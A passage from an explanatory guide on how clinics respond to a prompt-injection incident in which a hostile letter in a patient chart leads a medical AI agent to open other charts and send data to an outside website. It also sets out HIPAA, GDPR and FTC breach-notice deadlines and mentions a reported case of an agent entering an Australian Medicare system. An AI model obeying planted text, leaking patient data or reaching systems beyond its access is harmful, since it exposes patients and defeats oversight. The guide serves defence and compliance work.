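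4. Isolate the hostile text. Keep the original letter as evidence where the agent cannot read it, and remove the text from the chart, the search index and the agent's memory.
5. Check the patients' care. Find summaries the agent wrote after reading the letter, correct them, and tell any clinician who may have relied on them.
6. Repeat the attack in the test system, and reconnect the agent only after it fails.

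The third step is hardest when the outgoing request contains scrambled text, but the order of events can still narrow the list. If the agent opened charts at 10:02, 10:04 and 10:09 and made its only outside request at 10:05, that request could not have contained anything from the third chart. Unless the clinic can show otherwise, it should assume the request contained data from the first two. If the agent has memory, the list must also include what it had stored from earlier sessions.

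The fourth step takes longer than it sounds because the planted sentence may have been copied. A nurse may have pasted it into a progress note, or another practice may have imported the chart. The clinic should search all its records for the same wording and for other letters from the same sender.

### Who must be told, and when

Under HIPAA, HHS's *Breach Notification Rule* treats an impermissible use or disclosure of protected health information as a breach unless the organisation can show, through a risk assessment, a low probability that the data was compromised. *Breach Notification Rule Requirements Explained*, by the compliance company Accountable, lists the assessment's four factors as the kind of data, who received or used it, whether anyone acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

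If the agent sent a medication list to an unknown website, the clinic would struggle on all four factors in HIPAA's breach risk assessment. It couldn't identify the recipient or get a promise that the list had been deleted. The case is less clear if the agent opened the wrong chart but sent nothing out, because HIPAA covers improper use as well as disclosure. Access logs can help show that nobody saw the data, but only if the clinic has reason to believe the logs are complete.

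The main deadlines are as follows.

| Law | Who receives notice | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Affected patients | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery |
| HIPAA | HHS | The same 60 days if the breach affects 500 or more people; otherwise within 60 days after the calendar year ends |
| GDPR, Article 33 | The data protection authority | Within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
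| GDPR, Article 34 | Affected patients | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is likely to be high |

A large HIPAA breach within one state also requires notice to the media. The 60 days start on the day the clinic knew of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence, as Accountable's *HIPAA Omnibus Breach Notification Rule Explained* points out. A clinic that ignores a week of alarms about second charts may therefore have already used a week of the 60 days.

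The GDPR's 72-hour limit for reporting a breach will often pass before the investigation ends, so Article 33 lets an organisation report in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring organisations to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches. A European clinic should check whether that change has taken effect.

A supplier's delay in reporting an incident can use up much of the time available to respond. OpenAI discovered in August 2026 that its agent had entered the Australian Medicare statistics system in June. The agency responsible for the system learned of this on 10 September from an email sent to a general inbox, Infobae reports. A clinic's contract should name a person for the supplier to notify and set a deadline for doing so, in hours or days.

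In the US, the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) *Health Breach Notification Rule*, amended in 2024, covers companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records for consumers. After a breach, they must notify the people affected, the FTC and in some cases the media. They must notify individuals within 60 days of discovering the breach, and the FTC at the same time if it affects 500 or more people. Firms that store or analyse data for these companies must report breaches to them. An assistant that gathers records from several sources on a user's behalf would probably fall under the rule, but a chatbot into which someone pastes one test result might not.

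More records will soon move into such products. A change to HIPAA's Privacy Rule, published in November 2026, requires providers to send records to health apps that patients choose. Most of its requirements apply from 19 July 2027, according to National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy Rule Overhaul* (2026).

### The unfinished HIPAA Security Rule

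The Privacy Rule change does not alter HIPAA's Security Rule, which governs safeguards for electronic health data. The Security Rule already requires organisations to record and examine activity in systems that hold such data, and to re-evaluate their safeguards when their operations change. It sets no frequency for testing systems by attacking them.

In January 2025, HHS proposed more specific requirements. Organisations would have to run penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on their own systems, at least once a year. They would also have to scan for known vulnerabilities every six months and audit their compliance every year. The government's current agenda lists the proposal as a long-term action and projects a final decision in July 2027, according to Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027*. The previous agenda had projected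 May 2026.

That date is uncertain. In *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), the Electronic Health Record Association treats both a new proposal and a final rule as possible next steps, though it wants HHS to issue a new proposal. As of December 2026, none of the proposed testing intervals is binding. Even a yearly penetration test would be too infrequent for an agent whose model changes every few months.
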